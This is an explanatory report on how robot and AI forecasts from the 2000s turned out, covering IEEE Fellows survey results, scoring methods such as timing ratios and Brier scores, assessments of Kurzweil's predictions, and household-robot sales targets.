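# How predictions about robots and AI from the 2000s turned out

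## What did people predict about robots and AI in the 2000s?

Between about 2000 and 2013, many people predicted when robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would reach particular milestones. Engineers estimated when cars would drive themselves, companies promised household robots, governments set targets, and futurists named the year when machines would overtake the human mind. Many of those dates have now passed, so we can check the predictions. The predictions covered here are about household and humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots, machine translation, self-driving cars, and AI that matches people in all areas.

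This section starts with what robots could do in the 2000s, because that affects how we understand a promise such as a robot servant by 2020.

### The machines of 2005

The typical home robot was a vacuum cleaner. The American firm iRobot sold its Roomba for $199.95 around the end of 2002, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine. Sony had a robot dog, AIBO, and Honda had ASIMO, a walking humanoid 120 cm tall that could climb stairs. More than 100 hospitals used a wheeled courier called HelpMate to carry meals and blood samples. None of these machines could do general housework. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, a paper on robots in aged care, wrote that existing robots could not reliably find their way around a home, let alone handle the things in it. David Calkins, president of the Robotics Society of America, said in a talk that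 year that it was still hard for robots to recognise a face, spot dirty clothes or tell a dangerous fire from a pleasant fireplace, according to Modha (2006) in *anthromorphizing robots and deconstructing humans*. Calkins also lamented that Sony had dropped both AIBO and its small humanoid, QRIO.

Self-driving cars existed as research vehicles, some of which raced across the desert in contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers at NIST, the US standards institute, thought the rules for how such a car should behave would take two person-years to finish. Seeing the road was harder, and for that they wanted a new generation of sensors. They expected the first prototypes in two to three years.

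Translation software was free on the web but not very good. The best-known services relied largely on dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand, and in 2006 Google launched a rival that learned from large collections of human translations. Readers could get the gist of a foreign web page, but the translations weren't reliable enough for signing a contract. In a 2006 set of essays that opens with Ishiguro and Asada's *Humanoid and Android Science*, the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro conceded that computers did not fully understand language. He worked with typed text as a stopgap until speech recognition became easier to use.

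Most people who encountered AI did so through software that handled routine tasks. Pew Research Center's 2006 report on a survey of experts, *The Future of the Internet II*, describes programs that sorted email, filled in web forms and compared prices, but adds that most such tools contained no artificial intelligence. Researchers had mostly stopped trying to build a general thinking machine. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), they worked instead on specific scientific and engineering problems, and only a small minority still pursued general AI directly.

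Some forecasters were confident despite the limits of these machines, partly because the price of computing was falling fast. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Knowledge at Wharton that $1,000 bought about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) in 1990 and nearly 1,000 in 2000, and the magazine expected a million before 2015. Industrial robots of the time ran on 100 or less, so it was natural to think that robots had mainly lacked computing power and would soon have plenty. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went further, arguing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology as a whole grows exponentially and that the rate of growth is itself growing exponentially. By 2007 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was comparing the robot industry with the early days of the personal computer.

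Ageing populations were another reason. Sparrow and Sparrow found it remarkable how much non-military robotics research was promoted on the grounds that a shortage of carers was coming. In their own country, Australia, 13% of the population was over 65 in 2001, and statisticians expected the share to reach 24.5% by 2042. Joe Engelberger, who built the first factory robot for General Motors, estimated that a robot carer, leased for about $600 a month, and a part-time human aide would together cost about $2,400 a month, compared with $3,600 to $7,000 or more for a nursing home or live-in companion. He was also looking for investors to put up $500,000 of the $700,000 that a prototype would cost. Moravec was seeking about $5 million for a robot "head" that could see in three dimensions. Someone who is raising money has a reason to name an early date, though this doesn't make the two men's forecasts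 wrong.

### Who made the forecasts, and in what form

A *dated forecast* is a statement that a named thing will, or will not, exist or be in use by a stated time. Bernard Louvat, who ran the small firm Evolution Robotics, made a loose one around 2002 when he said that within 20 years there would be robots in homes, hospitals and "everywhere". Honda's statement that it expected ASIMO to help around the house "in the future" doesn't count, because Honda didn't say when.

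Forecasters disagreed about Engelberger's robot carer. Engelberger, an entrepreneur, thought a viable one would take about three years to build with existing technology. Oussama Khatib, a Stanford professor, thought it would take longer than that just to build arms that didn't injure people by accident. Moravec thought a robot that could move smoothly around a home and cook a meal was at least ten years off. Karl Ulrich, a Wharton professor of operations, doubted that the companies had shown why the public needed personal robots at all.

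Khatib belongs with the academics and engineers, and Engelberger and Louvat with the companies. Ulrich belongs with the outside critics, as do Sparrow and Sparrow, who thought a significant role for general-purpose robot servants in aged care was "exceedingly unlikely" in the near-to-medium future. Moravec is harder to place because he was a working roboticist with a company to fund, but he also made predictions like a futurist's. According to Pew Research Center, he projected that tiny machines with AI could displace humans in the next century. Kurzweil, the best-known futurist of the period, predicted in a book that the "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by runaway technological change, would come in 2045. Ian Pearson, the in-house futurologist at British Telecom, expected fully conscious robots with superhuman intelligence by 2020.

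Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, the small minority who pursued general AI directly, tended to expect it sooner than their colleagues did. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, other researchers polled 21 people at an AGI conference, and the typical answers for a 50% chance of various human-level feats fell between 2030 and 2045. The two polls used different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

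Governments and industry bodies mostly published plans and market forecasts. For example, an Australian research centre aimed to test robots in a nursing home by 2007, a goal that was also partly a prediction. The Pew report repeats a forecast that the market for microscopic electromechanical devices would grow from $8 billion in 2005 to more than $200 billion by 2025.

People also made public bets on the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market where the price of a claim about the future served as its probability. Around the time of the 2006 survey described below, traders put the probability of driverless cars by 2015 at 15% and of machine translation by 2015 at 67%, according to *Optimistic engineers*, a blog post on that survey.

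Surveys are the hardest form of prediction to interpret. Pew and Elon University asked 742 people, who were not a random sample, to respond to a set of scenarios for 2020. In one scenario, automated systems are beyond human control by 2020, and nobody notices the dangers until it is too late to reverse them. Although this scenario has a date, Pew wrote it to provoke debate, not to describe the most likely future. The written answers are often more useful than the scenario. One respondent said "true AI" was 50 to 100 years away. Another, the programmer Seth Finkelstein, called the whole idea a bogeyman that is "always around 20 years away, whatever the year".

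### What counts as coming true

*Human-level AI* means, roughly, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasters defined it differently, and their dates depended heavily on the definition. The 21 people at the AGI conference gave 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to seem human), and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. For their own later survey, Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions, and admitted afterwards that they should have said what they meant by "most".

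Saying that a technology has "arrived" is similarly vague. It can arrive as a *capability*, when someone has shown that it works; as a *product*, when it is on sale or in service; or through *adoption*, when it is in common use. Evolution Robotics sold a rolling robot called the ER1 for $599 unassembled. With a gripper arm attached, it could learn to fetch its owner a beer. A beer-fetching robot was therefore a capability and a product in 2002, but the likely buyers were hobbyists, and few kitchens had one. Ulrich's complaint was about this gap between product and adoption, since people who buy a robot because it is a clever gadget make a small market. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, made the point on a slide in a 2006 talk: "prediction of technology hard, of human reaction far harder".

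### The IEEE Fellows survey of 2006

The best single sample of what engineers expected is a survey of Fellows of the IEEE, the world's largest technical professional society. The society's magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, ran it with the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit forecasting group in California. The IEEE can name no more than 0.1% of its voting members as Fellows in any one year, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tech Experts Forecast the Next Waves of Innovation*. More than 700 Fellows answered online in February and March 2006, and Marina Gorbis and David Pescovitz wrote up the results in the magazine's September issue.

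The survey had two steps, according to a notice by URENIO, a Greek research unit. IEEE Fellows first estimated the probability that a development would happen in the next 50 years. Only those who put it at 60% or more then estimated when it would happen. *Optimistic engineers* gives the figures for self-driving cars and humanoid carers. Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions* gives those for microscale robots, which are about the size of an ant or smaller.

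| Development | Likely | Equal chances | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 26.4% | 30.2% | at most 43.4% |
| Humanoid robots caring for the elderly | 27.1% | 27.9% | at most 45.0% |
| Microscale robots | 52.9% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

(The "at most" figures are what remains after the other two answers. Some Fellows probably gave no opinion, as about 5% did on microscale robots.)

The publicity made the Fellows sound more sceptical than this. According to URENIO's notice, they doubted that self-driving cars would be in full commercial production "anytime soon", and a majority did not expect humanoid robot nurses in people's homes. That is true only if you count everyone who answered "equal chances" as a doubter. More than half of those who answered gave both technologies at least an even chance.

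For microscale robots, the error ran in the other direction. The press release that Fierce Sensors carried said 54% of respondents expected swarms of ant-sized robots within 20 years. But only the 52.9% of Fellows who thought the robots likely were asked for a date. Of those who gave one, 53.8% chose "11 to 20 years" and 9.6% chose ten years or less. Multiplying the combined 63.4% by 52.9% gives about a third of the whole group who expected the robots within 20 years.

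The group was also much smaller than 700, because Fellows answered within their own fields. The microscale percentages fit a group of 104 people (55 of 104 is 52.9%, 28 is 26.9%, and 16 is 15.4%), and the car and carer percentages fit a group of 129. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, the famous 54% represents 28 people.

The respondents may not all have been thinking 50 years ahead. Foresight Institute thought some of the answers were too cautious for a 50-year forecast, and wondered whether the follow-up question about dates had led people to think of 20 years. Newswise's announcement of the results described them as a forecast for the next 20 years. The difference matters a lot for the cars, because doubting that they will exist by 2056 is a much stronger claim than doubting that they will by 2026.

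The two-step design may well also make the survey's dates too early, because only Fellows who thought a development likely gave a date for it. About 65% of the Fellows thought commercial machine translation likely, and about 20% of those expected it within ten years. *Optimistic engineers* calculates that, including the doubters, this was about 13% of all who answered. At the time, the Foresight Exchange put the probability of translation by 2015 at 67%. A share of people isn't directly comparable to a probability, and the wording probably differed too, but the engineers do seem to have been more cautious.

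### Which forecasts to follow up

A forecast is worth following up here if it was made between about 2000 and 2013, gives a date, and was backed by a named person, organisation or market. This excludes Calkins's view that machines would "eventually" conquer cognitive intelligence, which gives no date, and the Pew scenario, which gives a date but which nobody vouched for. Sparrow and Sparrow's "near-to-medium future" is a borderline case, which is unfortunate because sceptics seem to have used phrases like that especially often.

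The forecasts that survive are still not a fair sample of what people thought. Famous predictions are much easier to find than dull ones, and predictions often become famous because they are wild. Pearson's conscious robots, for example, are on the Pew report's list of "seemingly 'extreme' predictions" by respected experts. The item that drew the most agreement in the Fellows survey was the spread of radio identification tags, the small chips that let a shop or warehouse track its stock. Fierce Sensors' *Sensors and privacy* reports that 95% expected them to become widespread, but hardly anyone quotes that prediction now. A collection of remembered forecasts will therefore probably make people in the 2000s look more excitable than they were. The surveys and betting markets are useful partly because they also recorded the boring questions.

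## How can a twenty-year-old prediction be scored fairly?

Anyone scoring an old forecast already knows how things turned out, so it is easy to read the forecast too kindly or too harshly without noticing. Applying the fixed rules below to every forecast helps, but the scores still depend partly on the judge's opinion. Several people have scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and their results range from 7% to 86%.

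### From a sentence to a score

The first step is to find the *resolution criterion*, the observable fact that settles whether the forecast came true. It has to come from the forecaster's own words. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend finding the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim before asking whether it is true. They warn against the old debating trick of stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and shrinking your own until it is safe. For example, a critic could stretch "robots will help in the home" to mean that every home will have a robot, while an admirer could shrink it until a single robot vacuum cleaner would count as success.

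Some predictions apply only if a condition is met. If that condition was never met, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was right, so the prediction can't be scored.

The next step is to decide whether the prediction is about capability, product or adoption. The verb usually shows which. "Will be able to" points to a capability, "will be on sale" to a product, and "people will use" to adoption. If the wording is ambiguous, the scorer uses the lowest level that the words allow, unless the world had already reached that level on the day of the forecast.

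In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, shows why that exception is needed. In February 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to be hidden in clothing and the surroundings. If smartphones and tablets count as fulfilling that prediction, it had already come true when he made it, because the BlackBerry smartphone and the Palm-based Treo both came out in 2002.

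The forecast then gets one of six verdicts. It is *on time* if the predicted thing arrived in the year named, *early* if it arrived sooner, and *late* if it arrived afterwards. If the thing hasn't arrived, the verdict is *not yet* when the date has passed and *open* when the date is still ahead. The forecast is *unscorable* if nobody could determine whether it came true. If the forecast gave a range, such as ten to fifteen years, the last year counts. A prediction that something will exist "by" 2015 is correct if the thing arrives in 2012, so *early* usually counts as correct too.

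The last step is to calculate the *timing ratio*, which is the number of years the thing actually took divided by the lead time (the number of years the forecaster allowed for it). As a made-up example, suppose an engineer said in 2006, "In five years you'll be able to buy a robot that irons shirts." The lead time is five years. Suppose also that a laboratory robot ironed a shirt in 2010, a company started selling such a robot in 2016, and hardly any household had one in December 2026.

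| Level | What happened | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A laboratory robot irons a shirt in 2010 | Early | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| Product | The robot goes on sale in 2016 | Late | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
| Adoption | Few households have one in December 2026 | Not yet | More than 20 ÷ 5 = 4 |

The engineer talked about buying, so the forecast is about a product and scores 2. But an admirer could point to the laboratory and call the engineer too cautious, while a critic could point to households and call the forecast a failure. Much of the arguing about old predictions is like this, with each side judging the forecast by different evidence.

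The ratio penalizes short forecasts heavily. A machine promised in one year that takes three is two years late and scores 3, while one promised in 20 years that takes 30 is ten years late and scores only 1.5. It therefore helps to give the years as well as the ratio.

The ratio of actual to predicted waiting time also can't be large yet for long forecasts. If someone in 2006 predicted that something would arrive by 2024 and it is still absent after 20 years, we know only that the ratio is more than 1.1 (20 divided by 18), even if the thing never arrives. People who named distant dates can therefore look more accurate than people who named near ones, because less time has passed since their deadlines. We also can't average a list that includes "more than 4", though we can often still find its median.

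### When the forecaster gave a probability

A few forecasters gave probabilities, and the *Brier score* is a better measure for them. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the gap between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. If someone gave 90% to an event that happened, and 60% and 20% to two that didn't, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1.

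The score still depends on the judge's decision. The Foresight Exchange's 67% scores 0.11 if the judge decides that machine translation arrived by 2015, or 0.45 if the judge decides it didn't.

Most forecasts from the 2000s came without a probability, and adding one afterwards would be a mistake. Ian Pearson expected conscious robots by 2020, but we don't know whether he was certain or just thought it more likely than not. The penalty for a miss is 1 if we assume he was certain, 0.64 if we assume 80%, and 0.36 if we assume 60%, so the score would mostly reflect our guess about how confident he was. We can't use the percentages in the IEEE Fellows survey as probabilities either, because they are shares of respondents.

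A bet gives some indication of how confident a forecaster is. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor on whether an AI will pass as human by 2029. If the stakes are equal, each man presumably thinks he is more likely than not to win, but we can't tell whether he puts his chances at 55% or 99%.

### Five counts of Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Its predictions are specific and famous enough that several people have scored them, so the book is a good test of how much a score depends on the judge.

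Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009. In early 2010 a blogger listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) went through the chapter item by item and counted 147 predictions. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

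Outsiders judged the predictions less favorably. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers rate 172 statements from the chapter on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They judged by conditions in the United States and allowed a two-year grace period, until 2011. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, on a website where volunteers earned points, followed nearly the same instructions, and their figures were 30% and 57%.

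Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. 34 people rated 105 statements, and about 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", while half were "false". The assessors rated the statements in 2020, just as the pandemic was moving classes and meetings online. Kurzweil had predicted this move online, but it didn't count in his favor because Armstrong had asked the assessors to judge the world of 2019.

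Dan Luu, a programmer, used a different list, from Wikipedia's page about Kurzweil's predictions. The list covers dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%, and said a more inclusive count would be 7 of 62, or 11%.

| Judge | Dates covered | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
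| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The first three rows all cover the same chapter of one book, so the differences between them mostly reflect the judges. The share of the chapter judged to have come true ranges from 30% to 86%. The last two rows cover other predictions, so their scores may also differ because of the predictions themselves.

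### Where to cut a sentence

The chapter has 63 paragraphs of predictions, but the judges didn't agree on how many predictions it contains. Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147, and Armstrong's volunteers had 172.

How a prediction is divided into statements can change its score. Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and that drivers could sit back once the car had locked onto the road's sensors. He added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Kurzweil treated the whole passage as one prediction and judged it wrong by about ten years. The volunteers assessed the claims about long-distance and local roads as two separate statements. One marked the first false and the second true, but wondered whether the second deserved a point.

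The same passage scores 0 out of 1 if it is counted as one prediction, or 1 out of 2 if it is split into two. An author who wrote ten passages like this would score 0% or 50%, depending on how they were counted. Wikipedia's version, which Luu used, mentions intelligent roads and driverless cars but leaves out the easy prediction about local roads.

Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about how to count these two sentences about roads. Some thought that "A, though B" makes two assertions, either of which could fail. Others thought that the second sentence only clarifies the first, because saying that intelligent roads are *primarily* for long distances already implies that most local roads are ordinary. The second view seems better. This report therefore scores a qualification together with the claim it qualifies, and counts the passage about roads as one forecast, which was wrong. It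 scores claims separately if they could come true separately.

How strictly the scorer reads the word "and" matters nearly as much. One prediction on Wikipedia's list is that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. That reading is defensible, but it gives forecasters worse scores the more detail they offer.

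Before recruiting the volunteers, Armstrong tested the marking on ten random predictions and found five at least weakly true. Another reader marked the same ten but required every part of a prediction to hold, and found one or two true. Each forecast in this report is judged by its main claim, with any failed details noted.

Splitting can also hurt the forecaster. If four statements depend on one invention and the invention doesn't arrive, a single mistake counts four times. The 34 assessors of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five statements. They rated all of them false, and each was about virtual reality or projecting a person's presence over a distance, so one large mistake was arguably counted five times.

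### "Available" and "common"

Different readings of words like "common" probably explain more of the gap between Kurzweil's scoring and everyone else's. He had predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. As evidence that this came true, he cites music players worn as pins on a blouse and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also counted as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product. A 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory even by 2015.

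When a prediction was worded more loosely, Kurzweil relied on the wording instead. He defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. In terms of the three levels, he offered products as evidence for forecasts about adoption, and for the vaguer forecasts he accepted a few products in specialised use as enough.

Luu rejected a similar item about displays in eyeglasses for the opposite reason. Pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use was nothing new. Under the rule above, the forecast would need something that didn't exist in 1999, such as a display on sale to the public. Kurzweil names two Japanese makers, Brother and NEC, but NEC's model wasn't due to go on sale until late 2010.

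Assessors also disagree about words like "widely used", which is how Kurzweil described cochlear implants (electronic hearing devices). In the 2019 exercise, the most common rating for that statement was "true", but the average fell halfway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". The assessors seem to have had very different ideas of what "widely used" meant.

The outsiders may have been too harsh at times. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that ordinary people often don't know about the newest products, while Kurzweil tends to overestimate how widespread they are.

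### Near misses

Kurzweil also defends predictions that come true a little late. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins his bet with Kurzweil, but she passes it in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. He points out that his critics say his predictions are off by decades or centuries, or will never come true, not that they are off by a few years.

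Marking every prediction right or wrong hides near misses, a reasonable complaint that the timing ratio addresses. Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002 about whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, a lead time of 27 years. If a machine first passed in 2033, it would have taken 31 years, so the verdict would be "late" and the ratio would be 31 divided by 27, or 1.15. Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil's ratio would still be very good. The method has no grace period because the ratio already shows how close a miss was.

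Kurzweil's prediction of a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009 is a similar case. One critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong", but IBM was already building one due in 2012. If IBM kept to its schedule, the ratio is 1.3.

Near misses can't explain much of the gap between the judges. The 12 "essentially correct" items add only 8 percentage points to Kurzweil's score, and the volunteers had already given him two extra years. Kurzweil expected those 12 things to happen soon, so part of his score depended on new predictions.

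### Easy predictions and adding up votes

Some of the predictions were almost certain to come true. Kurzweil's list of correct predictions includes "Household robots have emerged, but are not yet fully accepted" and a statement that virtual reality still lacks a convincing sense of touch. The top-rated statement in the 2019 exercise was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be boring, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse.

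It is hard to judge afterwards how difficult a prediction was, because things that have happened tend to look obvious. Armstrong argued that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance. When readers asked what rate chance would produce, he conceded that his comparison was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to calculate the rate.

The exercise lacked somebody else's predictions from 1999 for comparison. One reader remembered going through the book in high school and noting in the margins whether each prediction seemed right, but thought the copy had been left behind when college started. Without something like that, we can't judge from the 42% whether Kurzweil was a good forecaster, although it does make his self-assessed 86% hard to defend. Armstrong and colleagues concluded roughly the same, finding the predictions surprisingly good and the self-assessment very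 inaccurate.

Luu also objects that the volunteers' percentages pool all the votes on all the statements, even though volunteers could skip any statement. In the 2009 exercise, one person rated every statement, another rated 68% of them, and the others each rated less than half. However, *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight made very little difference.

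For 2019, the result depends more on how the votes are combined. About 12% of the votes were "true", but averaging the votes for each statement and rounding to the nearest rating makes only 3 of the 105 statements "true". Using the most common rating instead makes 14 "true". Scoring by crowd still requires judgement, and can make that judgement harder to see. For the forecasts followed up here, a single verdict with the reason next to it at least gives readers something definite to disagree with.

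### Forecasts that something won't happen yet

Some forecasters said only that a thing would not arrive before a certain time, as Hans Moravec did in his view that a robot cook was at least ten years off. These forecasts are much easier to get right. For robots to cook dinner by 2015, engineers have to solve every problem by then, and somebody may also have to sell the robot at a price people will pay. A forecast of "not before 2015" is right if the robot comes in 2016 or 2060, or never comes. Every extra thing the robot must do also makes the optimist's forecast less likely to come true and the "not before" forecast more likely.

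By Luu's account, the economist Bryan Caplan had won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by taking the safe side against people who expected dramatic change. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left at the end of January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. His record is excellent, but as Luu points out, someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

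A "not before" forecast counts as "on time" if the thing was still absent when the named year began, and as "early", which here means wrong, if it had already arrived. It gets no timing ratio, because someone who says "not before 2015" hasn't said when the thing will arrive. These forecasts are tallied separately so that a cautious person with ten safe statements doesn't appear to beat a bold one who got four out of ten right. The same rules apply to statements that things will stay as they are.

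A forecast that something won't happen before a given date deserves the most credit when somebody else was predicting an earlier date at the time. It deserves very little if it said "not before 2015" about something that nobody expected before 2040. Caplan's bets meet this standard because each one needed an opponent. So do some of the dated predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in 2018, when many people expected self-driving cars very soon.

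Many people at the AI@50 conference answered "never", which is the extreme case. No date can confirm that forecast, so it stays open unless someone builds a machine that disproves it.

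## Did household and humanoid robots arrive when predicted?

Simple cleaning robots arrived a year or two later than the industry had forecast. Robots that can do general housework or look after an old person still haven't arrived, although one forecast from the period was that robots would do nearly all physical work by 2020.

In *A Robot in Every Home*, an article for *Scientific American*, Bill Gates (2007) cited three of the best-known forecasts of how soon robots would be part of daily life. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers, expected seven million more personal robots by 2008. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be an industry worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. These organizations did not all mean the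 same thing by "personal robot".

### Seven million more robots by 2008

Gates's seven million comes from *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) about a survey it produced with the IFR. The survey covered domestic robots, which vacuum floors, clean windows or mow lawns, and entertainment robots, which include toys and hobby kits. By the end of 2004, makers had sold about 1.2 million domestic robots and just over 900,000 entertainment robots. For 2005 to 2008, UNECE and the IFR projected sales of another 4.5 million domestic robots and 2.5 million entertainment robots, so entertainment robots made up more than a third of the seven million.

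IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) reports that total sales had reached about 4.4 million domestic and 2.8 million entertainment robots, probably by the end of 2008. A heading gives the cut-off as the end of 2009, but the chart and surrounding text use 2008. Subtracting the 2004 totals leaves about 5.1 million robots sold in the four years, or 73% of the forecast. If sales then continued at much the same pace, the number sold since 2004 passed the forecast seven million in early 2010. The forecasters had allowed a little over three years and the industry took about four and a half, so the timing ratio is about 1.4.

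The previous year's forecast missed by a similar margin. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (October 2004) reported that about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers were in operation and that more than four million could be added between 2004 and 2007. I calculate, by subtracting from the later totals, that makers added about 2.8 million in that time and reached four million in early 2009.

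An even earlier forecast, from the 2002 edition of the survey, was so broad that it was nearly impossible to get wrong. It projected that makers would sell between 25,000 and several million robot vacuums from 2003 to 2006, according to Jurkat in *2.1 million domestic floor cleaning robots sold in 2023*, an IFR history of the product. The wide range fairly reflected how little data there was, since the only sales on record were 5,000 machines in Sweden.

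The 2005 release also included a much more accurate forecast for factory robots. UNECE and the IFR expected 1,041,700 industrial robots to be in operation at the end of 2008, and the IFR later estimated at least 1,035,674, which is less than 1% lower. The recession hit factory orders hard in late 2008, so it can't be the main reason the household forecast did so much worse. A likelier reason is that the statisticians had decades of sales figures for factory robots but only about three years of figures for robot vacuums, all from a period of very fast growth.

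### A robot in every Korean home

Sources give two dates for South Korea's target. Gates gave 2013, but UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) reported six months earlier that the ministry wanted a robot in every home by 2020. A We Make Money Not Art blog post quoting the minister, Chin Dae-je, *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*, also gives 2020. Gates may have been using an older or more ambitious plan. Both dates are scored below because both were in circulation.

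The ministry wanted robots that would clean, care for pets, read to children and identify visitors, and that would cost between $1,000 and $2,000. It planned to test five types, all on wheels, in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens in the autumn of 2006. Chin said the robots could be that cheap because they would get most of their software over the country's fast broadband network, much as a personal computer downloads programs. This was a sensible way to save money on computing, but cheap computing doesn't by itself enable a robot to pick up household objects.

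South Korea missed the 2013 date by a long way. In November 2012, Robohub's *US$ 316M investment in Korean robotics* (2012) reported that the government would spend 350 billion won over ten years developing new robots, including home assistance robots. It probably would not have needed to do so if every home was about to have one. The 2020 date was missed too. Robot vacuums are the only household robots that sell in very large numbers, and even they are far from universal. The ministry's robot was also supposed to do several jobs besides vacuuming.

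*Korea Looks to Become Robot Powerhouse* (Kim, 2009) described a South Korean government master plan under which the country's robot market would reach four trillion won by 2013. According to Robohub, the industry was worth two trillion won in late 2012, so it would have had to double in about a year to meet the target. This comparison is rough because a country's robot market and its robot industry aren't quite the same thing. The government's next target was 25 trillion won by 2022.

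### Fifty billion dollars by 2025

The Japanese forecast is the hardest of Gates's three to check, because the answer depends on what counts as a personal robot. The Japan Robot Association's own *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a “Robot Society”* (2001) predicted a home market of ¥1.5 trillion by 2010 and ¥4.1 trillion by 2025. Its "home" category included education, virtual training, rehabilitation systems for entertainment, communication tools and household equipment. At ¥115 to the dollar, roughly the rate when Gates was writing, ¥4.1 trillion was about $36 billion, so his figure of more than $50 billion probably came from a later forecast or a wider category.

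Both numbers required enormous growth. *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004), a review for a Japanese government institute, put the output of home robots at ¥5 billion a year. Output would have had to grow 300-fold in about seven years to reach ¥1.5 trillion by 2010.

Gates also wrote that the industry was already worth about $5 billion a year, but the IFR's figures are much lower. The 2005 survey projected sales of $3 billion for domestic robots and $4.4 billion for entertainment robots over four years, which together average less than $2 billion a year. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) put the value of all personal and domestic robots sold in 2018 at $3.66 billion, still less than the figure Gates had given twelve years earlier. The Japanese association presumably counted many things that the IFR left out.

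The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025. At the 2018 average price of about $225, those robots would be worth just under $8 billion. They would have needed to cost more than $1,400 each to bring in $50 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the IFR strongly discourages comparing its editions, as a different sample of companies reports each year.

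The second estimate is higher. The chart website Voronoi repeats figures from the data company Statista that put revenue from domestic robots at $13.5 billion in 2021 and project $22.8 billion for 2027. Steady growth between those years would give about $19 billion in 2025.

Either way, the industry was less than half the predicted size. The verdict is "not yet", but the timing ratio is barely above 1 because the deadline passed only recently. The 2010 forecast of ¥1.5 trillion is $13 billion at the same exchange rate. The market reached that size in about 2021 by Statista's figures, but hasn't reached it by the IFR's. I scored this forecast as late, with a ratio of at least 2.2.

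### What Gates got right

Gates predicted that a few home robots might resemble the humanoids of science fiction, but that more would be mobile devices that each did a specific household task. He thought these devices would be so specialised, and so unlike the robots in films, that "we probably will not even call them robots".

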